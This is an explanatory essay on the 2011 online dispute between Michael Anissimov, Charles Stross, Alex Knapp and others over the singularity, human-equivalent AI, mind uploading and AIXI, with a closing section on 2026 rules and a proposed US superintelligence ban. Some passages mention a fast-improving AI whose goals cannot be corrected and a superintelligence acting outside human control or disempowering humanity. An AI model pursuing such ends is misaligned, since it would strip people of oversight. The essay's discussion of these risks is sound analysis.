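# Accelerating Future's 2011 disputes with Charles Stross, Alex Knapp and other singularity skeptics

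## Who was arguing, and how did the dispute begin?

In June 2011 the science fiction writer Charles Stross published an essay on his blog doubting the singularity, a point at which machines smarter than people change the world so fast that earlier ways of predicting it fail. Michael Anissimov, who worked for an organisation devoted to preparing for such an event, replied on the blog Accelerating Future. Alex Knapp, a blogger at Forbes, then attacked Anissimov's reply. Over the following week an AI researcher, an economist and several other bloggers joined in, often in comment threads. The dispute was small, but the participants wrote down what they thought such machines could become, and they did so years before today's AI systems existed.

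A search did not turn up Anissimov's original posts. His words come from passages quoted on other sites and from comments he left there.

### The ideas in dispute

The singularity in its usual form comes from the scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. According to a Guardian interview with Stross, quoted in the blog post *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008), the reasoning is that if people can create an AI on a computer, that AI can design more powerful computers to run more powerful AI, and so on at an increasing rate. The interviewer added that the idea was already "old hat" for Stross.

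The loop in that reasoning is called an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself and so far surpasses human level. Most versions of the story involve human-equivalent AI, a machine that matches people across the general range of mental tasks, because such a machine could also do its designers' work. A hard take-off is an intelligence explosion that happens so quickly that people have little time to respond. Someone can expect machines to surpass people eventually and still think a hard take-off very unlikely.

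The possibility of a hard take-off is one reason the Singularity Institute, Anissimov's employer, cared so much about what it called Friendly AI, a powerful AI with goals designed to be good for people. If the intelligence explosion is quick, there may be no chance to correct a mistake in those goals once it has begun.

People used the word "singularity" loosely, which confused the arguments over it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had sorted singularity thinkers into three schools, and Anissimov took up the division in a post in early 2009. One school means little more by the word than accelerating technological change, while Anissimov's school expects an intelligence explosion. *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009), a blog post by a nonbeliever, called the division useful because critics so often argued about side issues. *The singularity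 overview and framework* (2012), on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, instead separates an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis, each with its own supporting arguments. That separation helps with the 2011 dispute, where a doubt about whether an explosion would happen could easily draw a reply about how dangerous or important it would be.

### Anissimov, Stross and Knapp

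Anissimov started Accelerating Future in 2006, and it had drawn more than six million visits by June 2010, according to the podcast host Socrates (2010) in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*. He was media director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and helped organise the annual Singularity Summit. He also raised money in North America for the Lifeboat Foundation, another nonprofit focused on future technology. Explaining the singularity to the public was his job, but he plainly believed in the cause too. He judged other technologies largely by whether they would help create superintelligence, friendly or unfriendly. "The rest is just decoration," he wrote, in a passage that a reader quoted under *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross*, a 2009 post on Futurismic, a site about science fiction and the near future.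 The day before he answered Stross in 2011, he asked his readers to join a network for reducing existential risk, some of them by giving at least 5% of their income.

Stross lived in Edinburgh and had a solid reputation in science fiction by 2011. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) lists several Hugo Award finalists among his novels, along with the newly published *Rule 34*. He assembled *Accelerando*, a novel about the singularity, from stories written between 1999 and 2003. It drew on discussions from the early 1990s on the mailing list of the extropians, a group of technological optimists with strong libertarian leanings. Stross had taken part for years without being an extropian himself. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), he explained that he kept getting email from people who took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot" and that he wanted to set the record straight,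 so he was mostly defending his own reputation.

Knapp, the newcomer, wrote the Forbes blog Robot Overlords, and Futurismic learned of his arrival there from Anissimov. In a comment on Futurismic, Knapp recalled writing a law school paper on the legal implications of the singularity when he was "totally sold" on Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea. Reading about neuroscience and programming changed his mind, and by 2011 he was calling the singularity "modern-day alchemy".

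In an early Forbes post, Knapp criticized an article in *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, that suggested advanced AI might prevent nuclear disasters like the one then unfolding in Japan. He replaced the AI in the article with a djinn from a magic lamp and remarked that the meaning had not changed. The article never explained how anyone would build the AI, and Knapp said it relied on "magical thinking". He later applied the phrase to Anissimov.

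### The exchange of March 2009

Stross and Anissimov had already clashed once, over Stross's *The 21st century: FAQ* (2009), a list of questions and brisk answers about the coming hundred years. It was online by 4 March, when Technoccult's *Charlie Stross's The 21st century FAQ* (2009) reposted part of it. Stross answered the question about the singularity with "Forget it." He called the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", borrowing a joke that likens it to the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried off to heaven, and said it would probably pass 99.999% of humanity by.

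Stross based that answer more on planning than on probability. Pascal's Wager is the argument that we should live as though God exists, since we lose little if we are wrong and gain everything if we are right. Stross proposed reversing it. If a singularity comes and takes an interest in us, all our plans are void. If it does not come, people who waited for AI to rescue them from rising seas or an oil shortage will have wasted their time. He concluded that it is better to plan as though it won't happen. This argument does not require the singularity to be impossible, and elsewhere in the same FAQ Stross lists AI among the possible sources of "existential surprise" in the century.

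Anissimov answered with a claim about probability. The singularity, he wrote, is not the rapture of the nerds but a very likely event for any intelligent species that survives long enough to be able to enhance its own intelligence. He rested this likelihood on two facts:

- intelligence is by its nature something that can be engineered and enhanced;
- the technologies capable of doing so already exist in early forms.

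He added that even if minds of a higher quality than ours are impossible, copying intelligence as a program or linking brains through computers would multiply what human thought can do by a factor of a hundred to a thousand or more.

If both facts are true, people can probably raise intelligence somewhat by technical means. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough that the process speeds up instead of petering out. Neither fact shows that this would happen, or how long the early technologies will take to mature. The first is also more open to dispute than Anissimov made it seem, since much of the sceptics' doubt was about whether engineers can build or enhance general intelligence. The fallback is in some ways the better argument because it requires only many copies of ordinary minds, though it depends on someone first being able to turn a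 mind into a program or connect one brain to another.

Anissimov then said that Stross's novel *Accelerando* "sucked". When Futurismic wrote about this, both men joined the comments, and the discussion improved. Anissimov promised to try to be nicer but claimed the right to rant occasionally. He found it ironic that Stross promoted the singularity in his novels but used his blog to tell people to forget it. Stross replied that an engineer cannot plan a machine around a part nobody has designed yet, let alone one nobody can define. He said he was agnostic about whether a singularity would be good for humanity or its nemesis, and that he had written about it because it was "a Really Neat Idea". He also said he would like to live forever but was not planning his life around it.

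Anissimov's answer to this conceded more than his original post had. He wrote that many singularity advocates thought it entirely plausible that a successful singularity would never occur. They were working for a cause they considered important rather than counting on rescue, and they saw any missing engineering pieces as a reason to work harder on them. He wanted people to stop portraying him and his colleagues as "nerds waiting for the rapture", especially novelists, because he thought they had tremendous influence over how people see the future. Stross thought this flattering but wrong, and pointed out that a single episode of *Buffy* reached far more people than his novels did. By the end, neither man was defending the position the other had attacked, but they still disagreed about whether an uncertain singularity deserved serious effort now.

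### June 2011

The second round began with Stross's essay, which was online by Wednesday 22 June, when Boing Boing published *Skeptical take on Singularity*. Stross argued that human-equivalent AI is unlikely; that mind uploading (copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer) would provoke religious conflict and suit human beings badly; and that we cannot test Nick Bostrom's simulation argument (that, under certain assumptions, we may be living in a computer simulation). By coincidence, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published his own case against an intelligence explosion the same day. Stross linked to it, and Hanson thanked him in *Stross on Singularity* on Overcoming Bias.

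Anissimov replied that Wednesday. He said Stross must be one of the only non-religious thinkers to believe human-level AI was impossible, though Stross had only called it unlikely. Anissimov attributed the belief's appeal to the emotions of "Romantics and non-materialists". Stross had also suggested that societies might restrict research on software that could be conscious. Anissimov answered, "Governments are not going to stop us," and said his side would do whatever it took, "within reason", to get a good singularity.

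The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, published a criticism of that line on its blog Futurisms. The writer saw in it "the logic of crusading totalitarianism", arguing that people who treat a goal as necessary will judge what is reasonable by that goal. The warning has some force, but it is a serious charge to base on a blogger's boast that he could always move to another country.

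The next exchanges followed quickly, all by about 23 June, judging by the title of Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*. Knapp published his response on Forbes, objecting that nobody can work around our ignorance of how human beings think, and dismissed Anissimov's first point as magical thinking. Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build general AI, disagreed with him in the comments. Anissimov then posted a second reply on Accelerating Future, in which he discussed models in which the brain reasons about probabilities, applauded Goertzel's "scolding" of Knapp, and told Knapp and Stross that they should be "cheering on the incremental effort" towards AI instead of frowning from the sidelines. Knapp apologised for the phrase "magical thinking", but not for the underlying objection.

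Futurismic's editor, who called himself an agnostic on AI, said that the phrase worked as an obscenity in this field and that people took it very personally. He also disliked Anissimov's "crowing" over Goertzel's support. Anissimov said, "my tone is always crowing, because blogging is too boring otherwise", which the editor thought an odd and perhaps self-defeating attitude for an advocate. In the same thread, Anissimov said he got the feeling that Stross and Knapp wanted AI to be impossible or difficult, and cited Knapp's prediction that a galactic empire would rise and fall before anyone simulated a human brain. Knapp replied that wanting had nothing to do with it, and that he would love a time-travelling phone box too.

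Much of the hostility arose because each side explained its opponents' views by their wishes. Stross described nerds waiting for a rapture, Knapp described futurists who believed in magic, and Anissimov described sceptics protecting a mystical idea of the human mind. Any of these descriptions might fit some person, but none bears on whether a machine can match human thought, and the replies to them took up space that the technical questions needed.

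On 28 June the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, published a commentary that placed Anissimov and Goertzel on one side and Knapp and Hanson on the other. Its writer was not neutral, and referred to the singularitarians' devotion to "Saint Bayes", after Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities that they liked to invoke. He thought that both camps had left out human beings, and that a singularity would come from people and AI joining together.

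At about the same time, Futurismic's editor judged that the core discussion was over. He apologised for billing it as a "slap-fight", especially to Stross, who had not meant his essay to start one. But Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* reports another reply from Anissimov, this time on how badly people reason about probability, and a comment from Knapp, who protested that he had been arguing for computers that complement human intelligence "THE WHOLE TIME".

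### The quarrel with Futurisms

Anissimov's relations with Futurisms had been bad since 2009. That November he accused critics of transhumanism of arguing from religion and of hoping to get immortality "through magic". The New Atlantis called his post intellectually lazy and dishonest. In the comments he conceded that he had read nothing religious on the blog and had assumed that its writers were believers. In 2011, when malware infected Accelerating Future's server, Futurisms made fun of him in The New Atlantis' *Transhumanist Tech Failures*. He answered that he always stressed that technology fails, and that this was why he worried about the riskiest kinds.

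The malware persisted. According to The New Atlantis, Anissimov wrote another post about his server, joking that the journal had already used the infection as evidence that a singularity would never happen. The journal's blogger denied having argued this. He said that Anissimov then edited the post several times without saying so, removing the joke, a reader's criticism of it and a comment that referred to the criticism, and finally deleted the whole post. Futurisms published a copy of the original and accused him of "silent censorship".

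This account comes from one side of the dispute, a New Atlantis blog that admitted to enjoying Anissimov's troubles. The New Atlantis also reported that he explained at least one deletion. He had withdrawn an earlier post that argued for deliberately warming the planet, and his reasons included the danger of a catastrophic release of methane.

The listing of the blog's posts in The New Atlantis places the account of the deletion after the June post about Stross and before an obituary of the cryonics pioneer Robert Ettinger. The nearest dated posts on either side are from 23 June and 4 August 2011, so the deletion followed Anissimov's first reply to Stross, probably in July.

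## Why did Stross think a singularity unlikely, and did Anissimov answer him?

Stross began his essay by conceding that he could not prove that a human-equivalent AI would never turn itself into something like a god, that mind uploading would fail, or that we are not living in a simulation. That would require showing that a very complex activity is impossible when almost nobody has tried it. He offered guesses about likelihood instead, and he thought the prospects poor. The essay, which CodeProject reproduced along with many of the reader comments, discusses AI first.

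### Would anyone want a human-like machine?

Stross's case against superhuman AI runs roughly as follows:

1. In Vinge's scheme, the road to superhuman AI passes through human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence grew out of human physiology, and it lasted because it helped our ancestors survive.
3. Traits that helped a primate survive are of little use to a machine, or to people who have paid for a machine and want work out of it.
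4. Builders will therefore leave out the inconvenient parts of human nature, such as sleep, laziness, unstable moods and motives of one's own.
5. So human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and superhuman AI with it.

Stross did not want, for example, a self-driving car that argued about where to go, or a robot housekeeper that spent its time watching sport on television. He thought people wanted computers that understand language and take hints, and he suggested that such a machine might even have a sense of self centred on its user.

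Stross also raised an ethical difficulty. If human life is valuable because people are conscious and intelligent, then anyone about to create a conscious program has to ask whether it would have rights and whether shutting it down would be murder. They also have to ask whether it would be genocide to breed programs towards consciousness with genetic algorithms, which discard most of the candidates. Stross called these questions "huge show-stoppers". He thought societies might restrict destructive research on borderline cases, much as they restrict research on human embryos, partly for fear that it would lead to inhumane uses of people.

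Stross predicted neither a hard take-off nor a slow one. He expected machines to become increasingly attentive to our needs, but with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

Stross's argument goes wrong when it moves from what builders will leave out to the conclusion that human-equivalent AI is unlikely. A machine that never sleeps or sulks could still match people at mathematics, programming or planning, which is all an intelligence explosion needs. Critics on an online forum popular with singularity believers soon complained that Stross and his readers kept confusing intelligence with consciousness. One of them wrote that something can be extremely good at reaching goals without having human emotions or thought processes. A commenter on Stross's own blog objected that he had considered only self-improving AI built on a human template. Stross's argument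 is fairly good against an AI that copied a whole human mind, including its quirks.

Motives are a harder case, because Stross could say that a machine with no will of its own would never try to improve itself. But people can supply the motive. A company may well want its machines to do AI research, and a machine that did so on instruction would complete Vinge's loop of self-improvement without any ambition of its own.

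One commenter considered another possible reply from believers, that consciousness and volition might come with abilities people do want, such as understanding language or driving a car, so builders would get them whether they wanted them or not. The commenter thought this increasingly doubtful, since machines had already managed half the usual list of such abilities without consciousness. If that is right, Stross's unconscious servants are possible. But it also means that machines can have human abilities without the rest of human nature, and Stross's conclusion about human-equivalent AI depends on the two going together.

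Another commenter argued that self-improving AI is much harder than it sounds. The program would have to change itself quickly without breaking itself, and with no model of a better mind to work from. This seems a stronger reason for doubt than any argument about what customers want, because it concerns whether an intelligence explosion could happen at all.

Hanson also doubted an intelligence explosion, but on Overcoming Bias he called Stross's essay "a bit of a rant". He wrote that most thoughtful singularity fans would probably agree that designers would make AI solicitous and spare it human failings where they could. But Stross had not addressed the questions Hanson considered key: when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, how far the growth will stay in one place, and how fast the world economy will grow as a result.

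### Anissimov's first reply

In a passage that Futurismic quoted, Anissimov told his readers that Stross's argument was new to him. In 2008 he had searched the literature for academic arguments against human-level AI and found little beyond Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* and the critics of Kurzweil in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*

Anissimov's misreading of "unlikely" as "impossible" matters because the two claims call for different answers. Describing one way of building human-level AI that might work is enough to refute someone who thinks it impossible. Someone who thinks it unlikely can accept that such a way exists and still doubt that anyone will try it, or that they will succeed soon.

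But Stross is partly to blame. His "short version" of the essay was that Santa Claus doesn't exist, and his closing forecast ruled out every kind of take-off without any "probably". He sounded more agnostic in the comments on his blog, where he wrote that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He said he was tired of enthusiasts who demanded to know how soon they could upload themselves.

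Anissimov did better in answering Stross's claims about what people want. He wrote that his side wanted AIs that try to raise their own intelligence, and added, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." This is a good reply because Stross had used the wishes of ordinary customers to predict what would exist, and one capable group with other wishes would be enough to prove him wrong. A commenter on Stross's blog made the same point and claimed to know half a dozen people, himself included, who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could.

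The qualification "if they could" is important. Anissimov showed that some people wanted to build human-equivalent AI, which few doubted, but his employer was a small nonprofit. If building it takes vast sums of money, what the funders want matters a good deal. They may prefer the obliging machines that Stross described, or they may decide that the most profitable machine is one that can do anything a person can.

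On regulation, Anissimov only boasted that governments would not stop the work, because his side could move to another country. The New Atlantis attacked his phrase "within reason" and compared his singularity to Marx's communism, as a destination everyone must reach even though nobody can describe it. The phrase sets no real limit, since Anissimov named nothing he would refuse to do, but the New Atlantis blogger relied on historical analogy to argue that it leads to totalitarianism.

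A simpler objection is that Anissimov's defiance did not address Stross's worry. Stross had suggested that people might restrict the research because conscious programs could have rights. Someone who fears that a program might suffer would not be reassured to hear that it will run in a different country.

### Uploading and the simulation argument

In the passages that other blogs quoted, Anissimov dealt only with AI. Other people took up the rest of the essay.

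Stross thought uploading was possible in principle, at least for anyone who does not regard mind and body as entirely separate, but he expected it to cause a fight over religion. If a computer can run a person's mind, he reasoned, then there is no immortal soul, and people who believe their dead are in heaven will struggle fiercely to keep believing it. He predicted a quarrel worse than the one over abortion and, by the end of the essay, "a holy war to end holy wars".

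Several religious commenters told him that their doctrines were more flexible than this. They said the soul might accompany the mind into the computer, or the computer might hold a mind without a soul, and that Christians had been discussing soulless intelligent beings, such as the dwarfs of myth, for centuries. A defender of Stross's argument answered that neither idea would prevent conflict. Believers who thought the soul had entered the computer would say it was trapped away from God, and those who thought it had not would say uploading kills people. That seems right, since theologians could accept uploading while many of their followers still regarded it as murder.

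One critic on the forum replied that religious opposition would not stop every country. He argued that China, Japan and Korea were largely secular and could develop the technology whatever Americans thought of it. Another reader pointed out that Christianity is very common in South Korea and that Japan is more religious than it looks from outside. The critic's objection still holds, because it requires only one permissive country with the right skills. But Stross had predicted that the holy war would come before uploading became widespread, which could be true even if somebody in Japan was uploading people in the meantime.

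His other worry was that human minds suit human bodies. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind in cyberspace to a deep-sea diver plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. Uploaded people would need software to turn every piece of data into something like a physical object, and AIs that didn't need it would outcompete them. Stross also cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, that people have an inborn attachment to living nature. He suspected that the body and its surroundings would be a harder part of uploading than the mind.

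Forum members replied that anyone able to copy a brain could also simulate a body for it. Uploaded people who wanted to compete with AIs could train themselves to use new senses, much as some people have learned to perceive images through a device on the tongue. Moravec expected many uploaded minds to streamline themselves for economic reasons. So the problem may be the cost and how human the result would remain, neither of which makes uploading itself unlikely.

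Uploading also weakens Stross's argument about AI. An uploaded person would already have motives, so engineers' preference for leaving them out would no longer matter. One commenter pointed out that if computers kept getting faster, uploaded people could think much faster than the rest of us, and reminded Stross that he had used the idea in his own fiction. A sceptic replied that chipmakers were already working at around 20 nanometres and approaching the size of atoms, and that stacking circuits in layers would bring problems of heat and cost. This is a reasonable doubt about timing, but it is quite different from the doubts in the essay.

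Stross spent the least time on the simulation argument. He saw its appeal, since it offers an afterlife without a god, but he suspected that anyone able to simulate their ancestors would not bother with ancestors as primitive as us. He also wrote that the idea seems unfalsifiable from inside the simulation.

Responding to the point about primitive ancestors, Hanson argued that even if very few of our descendants ran such simulations, we would have to multiply that small fraction by the number of descendants and compare the result with the number of real ancestors. Suppose, for illustration, that there will be 10^20 descendants and that one in a million simulates a single ancestor. That makes 10^14 simulated people, about a thousand times the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. The argument shows that a general lack of interest would not rule out our being simulated, but it does not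 show that we are, because nobody knows the real figures. It also does not address Stross's complaint that we cannot test the idea.

None of this bears on whether an AI could improve itself explosively. One forum reader guessed that Stross included the simulation argument because he was attacking a set of beliefs that the same people tended to hold.

Stross drew much the same practical conclusion from all three arguments as he had in his 2009 FAQ. He did not rule any of these things out, but he thought it unwise to live as if they would arrive in his lifetime. This is the safest claim in the essay, and it barely depends on the rest. It is also compatible with preparing for a singularity, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Anissimov had little to answer on this point after his own concession in 2009.

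### What Stross told Alexander Kruel

Stross gave further reasons by email to Alexander Kruel, who was asking people about the risks of AI. Kruel had written to both Stross and Hanson the weekend before they published, and jokingly suggested that this was why their posts appeared together. Hanson declined to be interviewed, but Stross replied, and Kruel posted extracts.

Kruel asked what milestone would make Stross expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Stross named a good working simulation of a human neuron and a good model of how the main parts of the brain and nervous system work. Even then, he expected surprises from hormones, the immune system or cells other than neurons. He compared talk of runaway AI to asking, in 1901, whether a flapping-wing aircraft would eventually lay eggs. He said the question rested on a series of assumptions, each invalid or at least highly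 unlikely.

He also offered an alternative milestone, saying he would start "stocking up on canned goods and ammunition" if someone showed him a household robot that could clean a toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans. A forum reader explained that cleaning a toilet is harder than it sounds because toilets differ in shape, colour and material, mineral stains differ from dirt, and the robot must move the magazines off the tank without throwing them away.

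Stross was joking about the ammunition, but his answer is hard to reconcile with his essay, where a robot housekeeper was his example of a harmless machine that people would want instead of human-equivalent AI. If good housekeeping takes general intelligence, then demand for obedient servants pushes builders towards the human-equivalent AI he thought they would avoid. Another critic had found the same weakness in the essay. Stross imagined machines that could drive, shop, cook and save their owner from a heart attack, but assumed that these abilities would not give them the means for runaway learning.

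Stross was much more worried about cheap genetic engineering than about AI. He cited an Australian experiment in which researchers added the gene for an immune-system protein, interleukin-4, to the mousepox virus and unexpectedly made it far deadlier. He took this as evidence that there is probably a short, cheap path to human extinction, and that scientists had stumbled on it almost by accident. He was terrified that someone might accidentally release a common cold virus that set off a cytokine storm, a violent overreaction of the immune system. These dangers don't require a superhuman mind, which helps explain why he had little patience with people who put the singularity first, but they don't make a singularity any less likely.

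### Restrictions in 2026

Stross suggested that concern for conscious software might lead to restrictions, and by 2026 a partly similar rule existed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", in a list that also covers bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company announced the change in October and said it would apply only to extreme cases with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing remain acceptable.

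Anthropic enforces its ban on cruelty toward Claude mainly by having the model end the conversation, Sood (2026) reported in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, though the company's general rules also allow it to suspend users who break them. In *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, CubicleZombie (2026) described the ban as a precaution, taken because Anthropic was uncertain whether AI could be conscious, though it had no evidence that Claude could suffer.

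Stross was right that this uncertainty would influence how people treat software. But he expected it to hold back research, whereas Anthropic's rule governs how users treat its models. The rule explicitly allows testing models, and it did not stop the company from building them.

The restriction that might really stop research has a different motive. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, including human-equivalent AI, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

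Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Sanders's stated reason for the ban was that a machine smarter than people might act independently of human control. According to the bill's summary, the agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. The summary does not mention whether the system might be conscious. Stross had asked whether switching off such a program, which the bill would require, would be murder.

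The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, so Anissimov's boast that governments would not stop the work has not yet been tested. The bill would also hinder his plan to move to another country, because Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone in the world from building a superintelligence.

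## Must we understand human thought before we can build a machine that matches it?

Stross had argued mostly about what people would want from a thinking machine, while Knapp doubted they would know how to build one. In the passage that Futurismic quoted, he wrote that many of the ways people think are unknown. Anissimov had suggested working around these gaps in knowledge, but Knapp thought this missed the point, because nobody could yet quantify the difference between human and machine intelligence. He added that apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots can all reason logically to some degree, yet their intelligence differs from ours in kind, not only in level. This account of his view relies on contemporary reports and on his comments at Futurismic, where he compared the singularity to alchemy.

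IEET reported that Knapp also thought computers were excellent at particular kinds of thinking and at helping people think. Players consult computers in Advanced Chess, for example, which is former world champion Garry Kasparov's version of the game. Knapp thought that even a machine that reached human level would be neither independent nor well-rounded, which was partly why he doubted that AI would improve itself.

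Knapp's point about measurement was sound. Nobody can say how long it will take a machine to match human thought without knowing how far it is from doing so. But that counts against confident predictions that human-equivalent AI is remote as much as against predictions that it is near.

The animal examples support his argument less than he supposed. Octopuses and apes evolved intelligence separately, through a process that required no understanding of how minds work. If several kinds of mind can solve problems, a machine need not think as we do to be clever. The remaining objection is that a different kind of intelligence might not cover the whole range of human tasks, as a parrot's does not.

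Futurismic's editor took Knapp to be relying on embodiment, the view that human intelligence depends on having a body and living in a physical environment, which is close to Stross's claim that intelligence depends on physiology. The same post included a fuller argument for embodiment by Athena Andreadis, a molecular biologist. She argued that large parts of the brain process signals from the body and its surroundings, and that a brain without those signals can misjudge things so badly that it hallucinates, much as amputees feel pain in a missing limb. She narrowed her position considerably in the comments. She wrote that consciousness might be possible in another material, though it would not be the same as ours, and that she was really disputing the idea that a particular person could survive uploading. Her argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that engineers could design an intelligent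 machine from scratch.

### Birds, brains and probabilities

In his second reply, Anissimov wrote that if Knapp and Stross thought true intelligence required an exact copy of the human brain, their view was "anthropocentric in the extreme". He argued that nobody had to copy a bird to build an aircraft, a fish to build a submarine or a horse to build a car, and he saw nothing mystical about intelligence that would make it an exception.

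Alexander Kruel, who had questioned Stross by email, complained on a forum that this missed the sceptics' point, since nobody doubted that AI could differ from human intelligence. He was right about Knapp, at least in the passage Futurismic quoted, where Knapp asks for an understanding of human thought, not a copy of it.

The history of flight partly supports each side. The Wright brothers built a plane without knowing how a bird's nerves control its muscles, but they had to learn how air behaves around a wing, and they built a wind tunnel to find out. They could also see at once whether a machine had flown. Anissimov's comparison would be more convincing if there were a theory of thinking that applied to both brains and machines, as aerodynamics applies to both birds and planes.

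He may have had a candidate in mind. Futurismic's editor mentions that Anissimov answered Knapp with "some discussion of Bayesian models of brain function". A Bayesian model describes how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 90 of every 100 animals in your garden at night are cats and 10 are foxes. You glimpse what looks like a bushy tail, as you would with 8 of the 10 foxes and 9 of the 90 cats. Of those 17 animals, 8 are foxes, so the chance that you have seen a fox rises from 10% to about 47%. Researchers who model the brain this way propose that it combines expectations with sensory evidence in a similar way.

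Such models are the kind of progress Knapp said was missing, because a programmer can put the same calculation into a computer. But they are far from a full account of thought. The example started with two possible animals and all the percentages, whereas a person in a real garden has to think of the possibilities and decide which are worth considering.

Anissimov's two arguments are also in some tension. Progress in modelling the brain hardly matters if engineers can ignore the brain as aircraft builders ignored feathers, and if that progress does matter, Knapp was right that building the machine involves understanding human thought. Anissimov could reply that either route would work, but a sceptic may then doubt each one separately.

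A third route needs neither a theory of intelligence nor much understanding of the brain. In July 2011, Cannon (2011) replied to the neuroscientist David Linden in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*. Linden thought Kurzweil's predictions were feasible but their dates much too early, because understanding of the brain grows only linearly. Cannon accepted this but suggested that people might still scan the brain's processes in enough detail to reproduce them in a computer. But someone has to decide how much detail is enough. If hormones and the immune system matter, as Stross suspected, a perfect map of the neurons would leave out part of what makes the brain work, and finding that out requires some of the understanding Cannon hoped to do without.

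### AIXI and the trouble with definitions

In a comment on the Futurismic post, Rick York took Knapp's worry further. He wrote that we cannot even define human intelligence or consciousness, and that if minds are deeply interwoven with bodies, an intelligent machine would be as alien to us as a visitor from space and we might fail to recognise it. Another commenter expected the opposite mistake, in which large numbers of people would believe that one AI after another was sentient, with no accepted test to settle the matter.

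When someone raised the same complaint about definitions on the singularity believers' forum, another member replied that a definition already existed, and that it was AIXI. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal general agent, one that tries to collect as much reward as possible in a world it does not know beforehand. The agent goes through these steps:

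1. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes.
2. It discards the programs that do not fit its observations so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
4. It uses those weights to work out the average future reward from each course of action, and takes the best.

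Suppose only two programs survive, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the agent treats the shorter one as four times as likely, giving them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If opening a door would earn 10 points under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, opening it is worth 8 points on average, so the agent will choose it over a guaranteed 7 points.

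The first three steps make up Solomonoff induction, a general theory of prediction. It extends the garden calculation to every explanation a computer could express, and it supplies the starting probabilities that the garden example assumed. No real computer can carry it out exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and there is no general way to tell which of them will run forever without producing an answer.

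Kruel thought AIXI did not bring a working machine any closer. He compared the gap between AIXI and real human-level intelligence to the gap between an abstract Turing machine, which has an endless tape, and a supercomputer with the capacity of the human brain. He added that proving one can simulate any physical process in some abstract sense does not enable anyone to upload himself into the Matrix. He thought it would be much harder to achieve a useful approximation of AIXI than to understand human intelligence.

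Another forum member answered that Kruel was systematically underestimating this material and that Solomonoff induction had immense theoretical and practical significance. Kruel's own comparison partly supports this. Alan Turing described his abstract machine in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and his theory showed that one machine could run any program. But it didn't include a way to make reliable memory, and AIXI likewise doesn't specify which explanations to try first when there is no time to try them all. So the definition is a fair answer to York's complaint about intelligence, though not to the one about consciousness, and Kruel is still right that nearly all the engineering lies outside it.

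### How long is a galactic empire?

Knapp and Anissimov also argued about timing at Futurismic. The commenters' names no longer appear under the post, but the replies identify most of them. Anissimov wrote the complaint about Knapp's galactic empire, since the answer to it begins "@Michael". Knapp wrote that answer, since a later comment responding to it is addressed to "Alex". Knapp also wrote the comment about alchemy, since the editor used his name when replying to it. The comment addressed to "Alex" is probably Anissimov's because it continues his side of the argument, but nobody addresses its author.

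According to Anissimov, Knapp's prediction about the empire came from a post about mind uploading. In the later comment, it became a claim that AI was more than a million years away, assuming colony ships would travel at about a tenth of the speed of light. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so crossing it at that speed would take about a million years, and stops would add to the total.

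The arithmetic is fine, but Anissimov had already called the prediction "pretty hyperbolic", so it is odd that he calculated a date from it. He also applied the million years to AI, whereas Knapp had predicted that the empire would fall before anyone simulated a *brain*. Anissimov's own comparison with birds implies that these are different achievements and that AI could come long before a simulated brain. Knapp said more plainly in the same thread that it would be "cool" to have general AI, but that he would be rather surprised to get it.

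Knapp defended his doubts by writing that the promises of the singularity are unlikely given the laws that govern the universe, as we understand them. He put those promises in the same class as a time-travelling phone box. Accelerating Future replied that he had not invoked any physical law. He had said only that we barely understand the brain, and had treated this as evidence about when AI would arrive.

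Anissimov, if the comment is his, had the stronger argument on this point. Every human brain is a physical object that thinks, so the laws of physics evidently allow matter to think, whereas nobody has ever seen a time machine. Knapp would have needed a physical law that allows thought in cells but not in circuits. Physics does limit how small and fast circuits can become, which might constrain a machine far more capable than humans, but that is a separate claim, which Knapp didn't make there.

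### Machines built without the theory

Fifteen years later, engineers have built the leading AI systems even though nobody has a full theory of human thought. They train large networks of artificial neurons, which only loosely resemble real ones, to predict text, and then reward them for good answers. They did not copy a brain or derive their designs from AIXI, though prediction is central to both AIXI and the training. They also cannot explain in much detail how the finished networks reach their answers.

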